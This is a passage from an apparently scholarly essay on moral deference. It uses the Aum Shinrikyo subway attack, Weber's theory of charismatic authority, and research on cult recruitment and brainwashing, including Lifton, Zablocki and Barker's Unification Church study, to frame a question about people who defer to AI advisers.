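# What Cults, Demagogues and Religious Authorities Teach About Moral Deference, and How Far It Applies to AI Advisers

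## What it means to hand moral judgment to a leader

Moral deference means accepting a moral judgment because someone else holds it, without grasping or weighing the reasons for it. Children defer to their parents, believers to clergy, and party members to party leaders, usually without terrible results. Much of the research, however, concerns cases that ended badly, in which followers let a leader decide what was right and then did things they would once have refused to do.

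One such follower, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon who had worked at a hospital in Detroit and then headed a national hospital in Japan. The Japan Times (1998) reported that he then began to search for what he thought modern medicine lacked. In 1989 he joined Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by the guru Shoko Asahara. On March 20, 1995, he boarded a Tokyo subway train with a bag of sarin, a nerve agent, pierced the bag with the tip of his umbrella and got off. Four other members also released sarin that morning. The attack injured thousands and killed thirteen people by the count in the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* (newspapers at the time counted twelve). Japan's Ministry of Justice states that the attackers acted on Asahara's instructions.

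Hayashi reportedly told the police that he looked round at the commuters, thought of himself as a doctor who worked to save lives, and hesitated several times, but went ahead because he could not go against orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Cult Doctor Reportedly Tells of His Part in Subway Attack* (1995) took this account from a news agency, which took it from a Japanese newspaper, and the police would not discuss it. But Hayashi returned to the same thought in court two years later, and broke down before he could finish the sentence.

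### Persuasion, deference, obedience and coercion

People often confuse four things that can happen when a person does what a leader says. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would have to change for the person to stop.

A persuaded follower has weighed the leader's reasons and found them good. If the leader recanted, this follower could go on believing, because the reasons would still be there. A follower who defers relies only on the leader's word, and would reverse position if the leader did. In debates about moral testimony, philosophers dispute whether such deference can ever be sound. A follower who obeys without agreeing still makes their own moral judgment. They think the order is wrong but carry it out anyway, out of duty, habit or respect for rank. A coerced follower acts to escape harm, and stops once the threat has gone.

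Aum's rules made it unusually clear where members had to defer to their leader. *A Pivotal Year*, an article on Japan in 1995, reports that the group's precepts forbade killing and that even senior leaders could not set them aside at their own discretion. Only Asahara could authorise a killing. Members did have a principle to appeal to, since Hayashi described a doctrine that permitted murder when the group's survival required it (*Aum doctor breaks down on stand*, The Japan Times, 1997), but Asahara decided when that condition was met.

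Hayashi himself is harder to classify. His statement to the police describes obedience against his own conscience, but his later testimony sounds much more like deference. In November 1998 he told a court that he had believed Asahara was practising religion with a pure heart, that doubting the guru's words had been frightening, and that it is extremely difficult to stand up to someone you believe in that deeply (The Japan Times' *Ex-Aum doctor testifies for Inoue defense* (1998)). Both may be true of him that morning. He gave both accounts after his arrest, however, and Japanese courts give weight to remorse, as the Associated Press noted in *Doctor convicted in subway gassing sentenced to life in prison*. The judge who spared him the death penalty cited his. By November 1998 he was already serving his life sentence and had less to gain, but he was testifying for the defence of another member,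 whose lawyers had reason to show how hard it was to refuse.

Another attacker with the same surname, Yasuo Hayashi, gave a different explanation. He testified that he had accepted the order reluctantly, out of fear. Hideo Murai, the group's science chief, brought the order and told the attackers they could refuse it. Yasuo Hayashi thought this cruel, because Murai knew they never could (The Japan Times' *Aum follower spread sarin out of fear* (1997)). His lawyers later argued that he had acted under threat of death. The judge found that he may have feared Asahara but was under no such threat (Ford's *Japan Cult*, a Voice of America dispatch (2000)). The court sentenced him to death.

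That ruling draws the legal line between fear and coercion, but it does not quite answer the psychological question. Ford also reported the belief that Yasuo Hayashi had played a key part in harassing and killing members who quit. If so, he knew better than most how dangerous defiance could be, and he had helped make it that dangerous.

### Weber's three types of authority

The usual vocabulary for explaining why one person defers to another comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who classified authority by the grounds on which people accept it as legitimate (*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, 1922).

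Legal-rational authority rests on a belief in enacted rules and in the right of certain people to give orders under them. People obey the rules rather than the official, and only within the limits of the office. For example, a tax inspector can demand receipts but cannot tell anyone whom to marry.

Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of long-standing custom. The follower is loyal to a person, such as a chief or a patriarch, but custom partly binds that person too. Talcott Parsons explained in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that custom leaves the ruler some discretion to follow his sense of justice or simply his whim.

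Charismatic authority, as Max Weber defined it, rests on devotion to one person's exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character, and to the order that person reveals or lays down. Weber took the word "charisma", meaning a gift of grace, from early Christianity and used it without praise or blame. His examples include prophets, war heroes and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who Weber thought might have been a sophisticated swindler.

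Weber did not expect to find any of his three types of authority in pure form, and they don't match the four cases above. He counted an act as obedience whenever the follower takes the command as sufficient grounds for acting, whatever the follower thinks of its content, and he expressly set aside the difference between submission and "sympathetic agreement". His types explain whose commands people obey and why, but not whether they believe those commands are morally right.

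For moral deference, the types differ most in what the leader can change. Officials apply enacted rules. Traditional rulers can in theory only restate rules that have always held, and Parsons observed that they present even real innovations as the revival of forgotten ones. A charismatic leader creates new obligations, and followers accept them because they come from the leader. Asahara had this kind of power, since he could license a killing that the precepts forbade.

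In Weber's account, a charismatic leader's power depends on followers recognising the leader's gift. They do so freely, because of some sign or proof, originally a miracle. Yet they also feel a duty to recognise a true calling, and the leader treats anyone who withholds recognition as failing in that duty. Because recognition rests on proof, the leader has to keep demonstrating the gift. If the leader goes long without success, and above all if followers gain nothing from being led, the authority is likely to disappear. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, whom a drought or a flood could force into public penance or even abdication, because people took such disasters as proof that he lacked the necessary virtue.

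Aum's history after the attack partly fits this. The World Religions and Spirituality Project records that 80 to 90 percent of members left from May 1995 onward, the month Asahara was arrested. But police had been raiding the group's buildings since March and had arrested hundreds of people, which would empty many organisations even if no one had lost faith in the leader.

In *Charisma Rules the World*, the historian Molly Worthen argues that Weber missed that charisma is something leaders do rather than a quality they have. She describes it as a kind of storytelling that invites followers into a larger account of what their lives mean. The criticism is a little unfair to Weber, who also cared less about a leader's real qualities than about how followers regarded them. But Worthen's account does add something about how leaders win that regard. It may also help to explain why some leaders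 survive failures that ought to have finished them, since a leader can fit a defeat into a story more easily than into a claim to work miracles.

### Routinization

In its pure form, a charismatic following has no salaries, careers or fixed rules. The leader calls disciples and intervenes as he sees fit. This arrangement cannot outlast him, and it comes under strain well before he is gone, because followers want families, incomes and a secure position. Weber used the term routinization for the resulting change from personal charisma to offices and rules.

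Swatos's encyclopedia entry *Routinization* distinguishes two main outcomes of routinizing charisma. On the traditional path, somebody inherits the charisma, as a king inherits a throne. On the rational-legal path, laws or rules determine who holds power. The most important form for religion is office charisma, in which the office is sacred and makes its holder's acts sacred, whatever the holder's character. Weber's example is the power to absolve sins, which martyrs and ascetics first held personally and which later passed to bishops and priests by virtue of their office.

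Routinization moves deference from a person to a post, which does not necessarily weaken it. It can also give followers a standard outside the leader, such as a rule or a precedent, against which to judge what he tells them. But some sets of offices provide no such standard. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, describes how a growing movement may acquire a bureaucracy in which the charismatic leader stays at the top and orders pass downwards. Aum had "ministries", an intelligence chief and a chief doctor, and its science chief delivered the order to the attackers. Offices like these extended Asahara's control without limiting him. The group's spokesman did not announce that its leaders would govern by consensus until after Asahara's arrest.

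### Groups, demagogues, exit and voice

"New religious movement" is the neutral term in the sociology of religion for a recently founded religious group, however the group behaves. Barker defines it as a group whose members are mostly first-generation converts. Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, had more than 4,500 religious organisations on file when Barker wrote, and she held that no activity is typical of new religions but untypical of old ones. She also wrote that converts tend to be more zealous than people born into a faith, that many groups draw a sharp line between "them and us", and that a charismatic founder often governs far more of the followers' lives than a pope does and is accountable to nobody.

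A high-control group regulates its members' information, relationships, work and daily life in detail. It may be religious, political, therapeutic or commercial. Many new religious movements do not fit this description.

A demagogue is a political leader who gains a following by playing on a crowd's fears, resentments and hopes, usually turning it against the institutions that might check him. Demagogues can be charismatic in Weber's sense, and Weber counted the Bavarian revolutionary Kurt Eisner as an example. They usually lack control over their followers' daily lives, since people go home from a rally to their own families and newspapers.

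A dissatisfied member can leave a group or try to change it from inside by complaint or argument. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice. Members who leave may lose, or fear losing, their family, income, identity or hope of salvation. In Aum, they could also be killed, as members had murdered people who quit. A man who found it frightening even to doubt could not easily use voice either.

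### The dispute over the word "cult"

Newspapers called Aum a cult, but scholars of religion have tended to avoid the word since the 1970s. Barker avoids it because in popular use a "cult" is a group that brainwashes, exploits and abuses, so anyone who starts by calling a group a cult has assumed what an investigation should find out. Richardson, in *Definitions of Cult*, discusses how the popular meaning displaced the sociologists' technical one, and the proposal to keep the word out of legal proceedings. People also disagree about what it means. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *The C Word*, point out that one speaker may mean strict control, another strange beliefs, and another merely a theology different from their own.

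The word "cult" has defenders. Rosedale and Langone (2015), who both led the International Cultic Studies Association, admitted that they had never felt comfortable with it. They kept it because no alternative had ever held the public's interest, which they needed in order to educate people. Their association declines to publish a list of cults, and it advises worried families to look at a group's practices rather than the label. Thomas and Graham-Hyde accept that the word is useful where it helps survivors of abuse describe what happened to them.

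Replacing the word "cult" has not ended the argument about it. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee in the Australian state of Victoria advised against using "cult" in legislation, because it has no agreed definition and draws attention to what a group believes instead of what it does. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) uses "coercive high-control group" instead. In an opinion article, *Anti-Cultism Down Under*, Doherty (2026) called this the old stereotype under another name. He has a point about "coercive", which builds the conclusion into the definition just as "cult" does. "High-control group" on its own is safer, because it can describe an enclosed convent or an army barracks without assuming that anyone is there against their will.

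### AI advisers and the four explanations

Moral deference now matters for AI because many people take moral and personal questions to chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 68,000 prompts and found that people increasingly used chatbots as all-knowing authorities on such questions between 2023 and 2026. Some theorists even propose that AI should tell people what they would value if they were wiser.

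There are four main explanations of why people hand over their moral judgment, and each gives a different picture of Ikuo Hayashi. If high-control groups manipulate their members into submission, by 1995 he had lost the independent judgment he brought from the hospital. If followers choose to join and are mostly able to leave, he was a seeker who had already tried one Buddhist group, preferred Aum and stayed. Other researchers hold that people obey because they trust an authority or share its cause, in which case his belief in Asahara's pure heart would be the main explanation for what he did. Finally, some philosophers think it is reasonable for people who cannot work everything out alone to defer to others, and they blame the sources that such people have learned to trust.

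These explanations differ on whether a follower can still judge for himself inside the group and whether he could leave if he wanted to. They also differ on whether he believes in what he is doing or has only stopped feeling responsible for it, and on how much of the blame is his.

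## The view that high-control groups manipulate members into submission

Ikuo Hayashi was an established doctor when he joined Aum Shinrikyo, and about six years later he released the sarin. On the manipulation view, so large a change has to be explained by what the group did to him as well as by what he wanted when he joined. The best evidence that an organisation can deliberately change people this way comes from Communist China in the 1950s, where the government ran a programme to do so as official policy.

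### Lifton and Schein on Chinese thought reform

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) reported on seventeen months of interviews in Hong Kong with forty people who had been through Chinese thought reform. Fifteen were Chinese intellectuals who had undergone it in universities or "revolutionary colleges". The other twenty-five were Westerners released from Chinese prisons, thirteen of them missionaries. Lifton usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner, often starting within days of their release. One was a French doctor, whom he called Charles Vincent, who had been in prison for three and a half years. Vincent began by asking whether Lifton stood on the "people's side" or the "imperialists' side".

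Thought reform consisted of confession, in which people exposed and renounced the evil in their past and present lives, and re-education, in which they remade themselves on the Communist model. The officials in charge regarded this as a cure, and Mao compared it to removing a diseased appendix. Lifton thought its power came from combining force with a sincere moral appeal, and he found it hard to separate the two.

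He used these interviews to identify eight features of what he called ideological totalism, the combination of an extreme ideology with all-or-nothing tendencies in the people who hold it. He meant these features as criteria for judging any environment, Communist or not.

| Criterion | What the group does | Example from China |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Controls what people hear, read and say, and in time what they admit to themselves | Participants knew that reports on everyone reached the authorities, but not always who had made them |
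| Mystical manipulation | Stages experiences that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose | A priest described the trust expected of him as that of a child in its mother's arms |
| Demand for purity | Divides the world into pure and impure by a standard nobody can meet | Intellectuals had to rid themselves of "ideological poisons" from the old society |
| Cult of confession | Demands constant confession, even of invented crimes | Imprisoned missionaries made lurid confessions of espionage |
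| Sacred science | Treats its doctrine as both holy and scientifically exact | Anyone who doubted the doctrine was "unscientific" as well as immoral |
| Loading the language | Uses stock phrases to cut off thought | "Bourgeois mentality" disposed of any wish for individual expression |
| Doctrine over person | Makes people reinterpret their own experience to fit the doctrine | Western prisoners had to see themselves as "evil imperialists" |
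| Dispensing of existence | Decides who has a right to exist | Some political prisoners faced execution in two years unless they made progress in their reform |

Purity and confession have the most to do with moral deference. If nobody can meet the standard of purity, everybody feels guilty, and only the group can forgive them. Lifton thought that people in this position come to judge their own characters by the group's ideology, and have great difficulty recovering a more balanced moral sense afterwards.

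Edgar Schein, a psychologist who studied fifteen American civilians released from Chinese prisons, described the process in three steps adapted from Kurt Lewin. In unfreezing, the captors remove whatever supports a prisoner's existing beliefs and self-image, such as friends, news and the respect of cellmates, until the prisoner is anxious or guilty enough to need a change. In changing, the prisoner takes on a new outlook, often by identifying with a cellmate who is further along. In refreezing, the new outlook settles because the people around the prisoner confirm it, though it may not last if those people are no longer around.

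The programme produced confessions much more reliably than converts. Lifton rejected the popular picture of "brainwashing" as an irresistible method of controlling minds. The psychologist Dick Anthony, a critic of brainwashing theories, counted only two of Lifton's forty subjects who came out expressing sympathy for Communism, and one or two of Schein's fifteen. None of them became a Communist. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki (2005) quoted this count while defending his own theory against Anthony, and did not dispute it. But Lifton's sample probably understates the programme's effect, at least among the Chinese, since many of his Chinese subjects had left the mainland because they had reacted badly to it. Those it had won over were less likely to be in Hong Kong, where Lifton interviewed his subjects.

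### From prisons to religious groups

Unlike the Westerners Lifton studied, a young American at a religious retreat could usually leave. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had taken part in the early research on thought reform, argued that psychological pressure could replace physical force and might even work better. On this account, a group can hide its identity from recruits, surround them with affection and then make them feel guilty about pulling away. Recruits may form strong attachments before they learn what they have joined, and they cannot consent to a process they do not know is happening.

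Lifton came to a similar conclusion about some groups. In a 1989 preface, he wrote that cults have a charismatic leader who is increasingly worshipped, use patterns of thought reform, and exploit ordinary members from above. He had also learned that people trying to talk members out of such groups were using his chapter on the eight criteria. Leaders of the groups were studying it too, supposedly to make sure the description did not fit them.

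In *How Cults Manipulate a Person's Thinking and Behavior*, the sociologist Janja Lalich treats Lifton's eight themes as a scale: the more of them a group shows, the more restrictive it is and the more effective its thought reform. This is more useful than a pass-or-fail test because, as Lifton acknowledged, every organisation uses some loaded language. But counting a group's features can show only what it attempts, not how many members change as a result.

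### The task force report and the courts

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association appointed Singer to chair a task force on "deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control". The responsible board saw the report in the autumn of 1986 and at first reacted fairly warmly. Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that most board members thought the report was good, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope.

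The board then sent the report to reviewers and rejected it in May 1987. The American Psychological Association (1987) wrote in a memorandum to the task force that the report lacked scientific rigour and an "evenhanded critical approach". One outside reviewer, Jeffrey Fisher, pointed out that no good data existed and that the report relied on press stories and other anecdotes. He added that the dependency it described could also occur in psychotherapy or between doctors and patients. The other, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, called brainwashing a sensationalist explanation that explained nothing. He tended to agree that the groups' leaders were dishonest, but doubted that psychological theory could support this moral judgment. He later criticised colleagues who worked too closely with such groups.

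Critics of the manipulation view often overstate this episode by citing it as a scientific verdict against that view. In the same memorandum, the board said that it did not have enough information to take a position. In February 1987 the association had joined a court brief arguing that the scientific community did not accept Singer's theory, but it withdrew in March. According to Fowler and Bigg (1989), the vote to withdraw was narrow and the reason was procedural, since the task force had not yet reported. The board did establish that by 1987 Singer and her colleagues had not produced evidence that would satisfy their own profession.

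The brief concerned David Molko and Tracy Leal, two former members of the Unification Church who were suing it. They said recruiters had denied belonging to the church and had then used subtle "mind-control" techniques to convert them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), six of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California allowed the fraud claims to go to trial. They held that the state could not judge the church's beliefs but could restrict its conduct, including tricking people into undergoing coercive persuasion. They did not find that anyone had been brainwashed. The seventh judge, Anderson, objected in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity* that "systematic manipulation of social influences" was another name for religious persuasion, which the First Amendment protects.

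Two years later, a federal court in California was less receptive to a claim of brainwashing in *US v Fishman*. The defendant, on trial for mail fraud, wanted to plead insanity on the ground that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The sociologist Richard Ofshe was ready to testify that the church had manipulated the defendant for nearly ten years, until he no longer saw the fraud as reprehensible. The court excluded testimony about coercive persuasion in religious groups because scientists did not generally accept the theory. The two cases do not really conflict, because the fraud claim in *Molko* began with a recruiter's lie, and a court can investigate whether a recruiter lied without settling what later happened in the recruit's mind.

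### Zablocki's narrower theory

Zablocki tried to rescue the idea of brainwashing by narrowing it. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he proposed that brainwashing helps explain why people stay in a group, as one of several things that make leaving harder. He did not use it to explain why people join, because he thought charismatic leaders can always attract plenty of people who are searching for something, without any special technique.

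He set out the full theory in 2001, in eight definitions and twelve hypotheses. The aim of brainwashing, as he defined it, is to produce a "deployable agent", someone who goes on obeying the group uncritically when nobody is watching. Carrying sarin onto a train is a task for such a person, because the group cannot easily supervise it. Brainwashing takes place only in totalist groups, and not in all of those. It has three phases:

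1. In the stripping phase, the group attacks a member's old convictions and relationships and associates them with guilt or confusion. The member becomes hungry for new ones.
2. In the identification phase, the member begins to imitate the group's convictions and gets used to a cycle of distress and comfort. The group has become very important, but life outside it is still conceivable.
3. In the phase of symbolic death and rebirth, the member comes to feel that the new convictions and the new self are truly his own, often with a sense of having come out of a tunnel.

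Two changes happen across all three phases. The first is "hyper credulity", a readiness to adopt whatever the leader currently believes and hold it as a deep conviction until he changes his mind. The second is "relational enmeshment", in which members' self-esteem depends on belonging to the group. The two reinforce each other, because giving up old convictions is painful and only people who have been through it seem to understand the pain.

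The central hypothesis is that this process raises members' exit costs, meaning how hard leaving feels to them. Zablocki measured exit costs by the bribe it would take to get someone out, so a member who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than one who would refuse anything under $1,000,000. Most of these costs are spiritual or emotional, and an observer may have to infer them from a member's panic at the thought of losing the group. Once leaving has become unbearable, it makes sense for the member to comply with almost any demand, in some cases even a demand to commit suicide.

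Brainwashing takes time and staff, but it saves resources the group would otherwise use to watch its members. Zablocki expected groups to keep up the practice only where it saves more than it uses. This implies that leaders will concentrate on the members whose unsupervised obedience is worth most to them and leave many others more or less alone.

Zablocki combined hyper credulity with high exit costs, which this report treats as different things. Hyper credulity is an extreme form of moral deference, because the member accepts the leader's judgment whatever it is. High exit costs can make a member obey even while privately thinking the leader is wrong. Hayashi's remark that it was frightening to doubt the guru's words could describe either.

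### Anthony's objection and Zablocki's reply

Anthony answered with a 103-page critique. Zablocki divided it into 98 propositions and assessed whether each one disputed the theory, was relevant to it and was correct. He found none that met all three criteria, but this result carries less weight because he was judging criticism of a theory he defended.

About a third of the propositions concerned free will. Anthony argued that any theory of brainwashing assumes the victim has lost free will, and that no observation could confirm or refute this assumption. Zablocki replied that he meant only that leaving had become harder. He compared members to battered wives who overestimate how much leaving would harm them. Some overcome their fear and leave, so they still have free will, but nobody concludes that the fear had no effect. This seems a good answer, because people can be free to leave and still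 find it very hard.

Anthony's demand for evidence was harder to meet. He argued that Zablocki would at least have to show that fewer people leave totalist groups than other groups, preferably with evidence that members consciously wanted to leave and could not bring themselves to do it. He noted that Zablocki had conceded there was no evidence of lower turnover in totalist religious groups. Zablocki replied that turnover is the wrong measure, because an organisation can lose most of its recruits and still keep a stable, highly committed core. Since how hard it is to leave varies from person to person, he said, researchers should measure it in the same person before and after the process, by questionnaire if necessary, to see whether it has increased.

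Zablocki was right that a group's average turnover is weak evidence about a process that the group may apply to only a few members. But his own test, which relies on exit costs, would not settle the matter either, because exit costs rise in any relationship that is going well. A happily married woman would want more money to leave her husband after ten years than after one. To show that members are trapped, a researcher also needs evidence that they wanted to leave, which is the second part of Anthony's test. In his reply, Zablocki concentrated on showing that exit costs can be measured and said little about whether members wanted to leave. He also deliberately left aside how often brainwashing occurs.

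Zablocki suggested a way to tell uncritical obedience from real agreement, by watching who changes their mind first. He thought that when leader and followers simply agree, either may change position first, but when followers obey uncritically, the leader always does and they follow very quickly. The idea is useful well beyond religious groups. However, a leader who offers good new arguments will also tend to change position first, so the most informative cases are those in which he gives no reason for the change, or later changes back.

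### Bounded choice and attachment

Lalich and the social psychologist Alexandra Stein each spent years in a political group of the kind they later studied. Both tried to explain how members can feel free while living under severe restrictions.

Lalich called her account "bounded choice". Members accept a leader's authority and a belief system that promises to transform them. Formal rules then govern their conduct, while pressure from fellow members teaches them what to think and feel. These form a closed system in which contrary evidence does not count, and members choose among the few options it leaves open. Kent and Lindquist (2020) quote her in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* as saying that free will "has not been taken away, but it has been restricted and distorted". She holds members responsible for what they do, but asks us to judge it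 in context. On this reading, Hayashi made a choice on the train, but by then he could barely see refusing as an option.

Stein starts from attachment theory, the study of how children bond with the people who care for them. A frightened child runs to its parent. If the parent is also the source of the fear, the child is caught between approaching and fleeing, and may become too confused to do either. Stein argues that high-control groups put adults in the same position. The group cuts members off from other close relationships, frightens them, and offers itself as the only refuge. The more the group frightens them, the more tightly they cling to it, and they become less able to think clearly about it. This would explain why harsh treatment does not always drive people away. Stein also goes further than Lalich by denying that members believe and act of their own free will.

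Kent and Lindquist think the dispute about free will may be close to settled, and they cite Eileen Barker, an unlikely source for their side. Her 1984 study of the Unification Church found that most people who attended its workshops never joined. She later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber, and concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to what might arguably be an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Barker thus concedes that extreme control can happen, but this case does not show that it is common, and a trainee suicide bomber is very different from the average convert.

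Personal history influenced both sides of this argument. Lalich and Stein wrote as former members, while Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba. He had left graduate school soon after discovering Baba and worked as a bookshop clerk while writing mystical poetry. Later he heard a lawyer describe winning a case in which a student's decision to leave medical school, work as a janitor and meditate served as evidence of brainwashing, and he recognised himself in the student. These histories help to explain why the two sides found it so hard to agree on what would count as evidence, though they don't make either side wrong.

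### The dispute in 2026

The two camps still disagree sharply. Corvaglia, in *The Price of Belief* (2026), groups Zablocki, Lalich and Stein with scholars who accept that coercive persuasion exists or who stress exploitation, and Barker with those who regard membership as a free decision. He argues that Barker's side relies, whether or not its members admit it, on rational choice theory, the economists' model in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of their choices. He adds that psychologists have shown how poorly this model describes real decisions. He also accuses defenders of controversial groups of joining libertarian organisations as a political strategy to protect those groups from scrutiny.

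The second charge concerns motives, which have no bearing on whether groups manipulate their members. The first is a problem for Corvaglia's own side, because Zablocki also built his theory on rational choice. In his theory, brainwashed members comply because they would now lose too much by leaving. The two sides disagree about whether a group can distort what members think they would lose, and someone could believe it can while accepting that people generally weigh gains and losses.

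The quality of the evidence is also disputed. CREST's *twist how beliefs may come and go* (2026) points out that people who leave on bad terms tend to describe a group more negatively, especially if those around them disapprove of it, and holds that coercive control is much rarer than stories of mind control. This is a good reason to treat former members' accounts with caution. Current members' accounts need the same caution because, on the manipulation view, they would be the least likely to notice that they were being manipulated.

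### Who stays, and what would free them

The strong form of the manipulation view implies that most of a skilled group's recruits will stay, and the high dropout rates that Barker and others found are strong evidence against this. Zablocki's version allows for many dropouts. It predicts that the people who stay will be those who have gone through the whole process and have few close ties left outside, whether or not they were especially gullible or devout when they joined. They should panic at the thought of expulsion and adopt the leader's new positions as soon as he announces them, and being physically free to leave should make little difference to them.

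Arguing with members about doctrine should not help much, since people tend to defend their convictions harder under direct attack. Restoring what the group took away should help more. Lifton thought members could begin to trust their doubts once the group's control of communication loosened enough for them to share those doubts with someone else. If Stein is right, a single close relationship outside the group's control could matter more than any amount of information. And if members overestimate how hard leaving would be, meeting former members who are managing well should make it seem easier, as should having a place to live and a family willing to take them back.

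If Schein was right about how much a person's new outlook depends on the people around them, removing someone from the group altogether should have the largest effect. Hayashi's arrest separated him from the group, and within a few years he was testifying against the beliefs he had killed for, though he also had legal reasons to show remorse.

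## The view that followers choose to join and are mostly able to leave

Ikuo Hayashi was searching for something before he found Aum Shinrikyo, and many sociologists of religion would say that search helps explain why he joined. They argue that people mostly join demanding groups for reasons that make sense to them, and that most of those who come to regret it leave without an arrest or a rescue. Their best-known evidence is Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, whose members newspapers called "Moonies" after its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon.

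### Barker's study of the Unification Church

The study began when a member of the church asked Barker to carry it out. He was worried that another sociologist was about to lecture on the church using only press reports and the account of one disaffected former member. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that it took about two years before she could start on her own terms. These included independent funding and a complete list of British members, from which she could pick interviewees at random instead of meeting the ones the church preferred.

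Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 224 British members, 217 people who attended a workshop and 1,621 who applied to attend one, all from 1978 and 1979.

The workshops were the obvious place to look for brainwashing. They were residential weekends, cut off from the outside world, where guests could rarely talk to each other without a member listening. Members often accompanied guests even to the bathroom, and they paid them many compliments. The Spectator (1984) quoted Barker as recalling that someone in Liverpool had told her she had a beautiful nose.

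To test whether people joined by choice, Barker had to define choice in a way she could observe. Barker's *In God's Name* explains that people choose when they can foresee more than one possible future and use their own experience and existing values to decide between them. If the workshop alone determined the outcome, those values and experiences would make no difference, and everyone who attended would join.

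### What happened to the workshop guests

Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Her source for these results is page 146 of her book *The making of a Moonie* (1989, first published in 1984), in the chapter "Choice or Brainwashing?".

Other writers report different percentages from the same study. The economist Laurence Iannaccone gives two sets in an article on suicide bombing, *The Market for Martyrs* (2006). The Passantinos, who used Barker's results to argue against the idea of mind control, give another.

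| Who reports it | Out of whom | Joined for more than a week | Still members later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Spectator | People at two-day workshops | 10% | 4% after two years |
| The Passantinos | About 1,000 people at overnight programmes in 1979 | 8% | Under 4% after two years |
| Iannaccone | People at two-day workshops | "Fewer than 25 percent" | 5% after one year |
| Iannaccone | Everyone who visited a centre at least once | Not given | Under 0.5% after two years |

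Most of these figures fit together. The 5 percent and the 4 percent describe the same kind of guest one year and two years on. The Passantinos also report that 90 percent had no further involvement, so the gap between 10 and 8 percent may be people who joined but left within a week. The figure of under 0.5 percent is much lower because it includes visitors who never went to a workshop. The exception is "fewer than 25 percent", which is consistent with 8 or 10 percent but suggests a much higher number. Iannaccone gives no page reference for it, and Barker's own figure of 90 percent who did not join is the better guide.

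Of every 1,000 people who attended, about 900 went home without joining. Roughly 80 stayed for more than a week, 50 were members after a year, and just under 40 after two. An irresistible technique would have turned all 1,000 into members, and if it were also irreversible, they would all still have been members two years later. Barker notes that Marc Galanter found much the same in a study of 104 potential converts in the United States.

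This refutes the claim that the workshops were irresistible, but it does not show that the 80 who stayed chose freely, because a technique might overwhelm a susceptible minority and leave everyone else unaffected. Barker therefore compared the joiners with the guests who did not join, and both groups with people of similar age and background who had nothing to do with the church. The joiners were not weak or especially suggestible. They were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and were often looking for a religious answer to the world's problems, as one would expect if people's existing values helped decide whether they joined. A few members had joined after reading the church's scripture by themselves, without attending a workshop.

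### The critics' reply

Michael Langone and other critics replied that almost 4 percent is a remarkably high recruitment rate. They estimated that only about 1 percent of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and those people then went home to their jobs and families. Barker's 4 percent became full-time missionaries after a short workshop. The critics added that no responsible advocate of the theory had claimed that mind control works on everybody.

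The comparison with Graham is weaker than it looks, because people at a workshop were already interested enough to give up a weekend. A rally audience is closer to the people who visited a Unification centre at least once, and under 0.5 percent of those were members two years later. Even so, giving up a career is a far greater commitment than walking to the front of a stadium. To judge whether 4 percent is high, a researcher would need a comparable figure from an openly run organisation that requires equally complete commitment, such as a religious order that invites people to a retreat.

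If critics of this view define mind control by a group's methods and not by its results, then a low recruitment rate cannot refute their claim, but they also cannot cite a high rate as evidence for it.

Barker's critics were right that many clinicians held more careful views than the one she tested, but she had not invented the strong version. From the mid-1970s, people were telling anxious parents that their adult children had fallen victim to nearly irresistible techniques and that only a "deprogrammer" could save them. Deprogrammers kidnapped members and held them until they renounced the group, sometimes charging tens of thousands of dollars. Statistically, most of these members would have left anyway, but according to Barker, many went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

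### Friends first, beliefs later

Iannaccone goes further than Barker and treats joining as a rational choice. Barker thinks rational choice theory is either a tautology or wrong, because various quirks and moral feelings stop people from taking the most efficient route to their goals. Corvaglia's charge that her side depends on the theory therefore applies much better to Iannaccone than to her.

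Iannaccone argues that much of what converts gain is company. He draws on a study by the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who observed the Unification Church in San Francisco in the 1960s, when it had about a dozen young members. Its missionary, Young Oon Kim, had tried lectures and press releases, and the group later tried radio spots and public meetings, but none of these won anyone over. Her first three converts were neighbouring housewives who had befriended her after she rented a room from one of them. Several of their husbands joined next, and then the husbands' friends from work. People who liked the doctrine almost never joined if they had close friends outside the group who disapproved of it.

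When members were later asked why they had converted, they talked about the irresistible truth of the scripture. But Lofland and Stark had met many of them earlier, when these members still found their new friends' beliefs rather odd. So people may commit themselves to a group before they have accepted, or even understood, its moral claims. However, the evidence is more limited than its fame suggests. Stark later admitted that he and Lofland had collected too little information about people who spent time with the group and never joined. Barker's study supplied that comparison.

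### Why strict demands attract committed members

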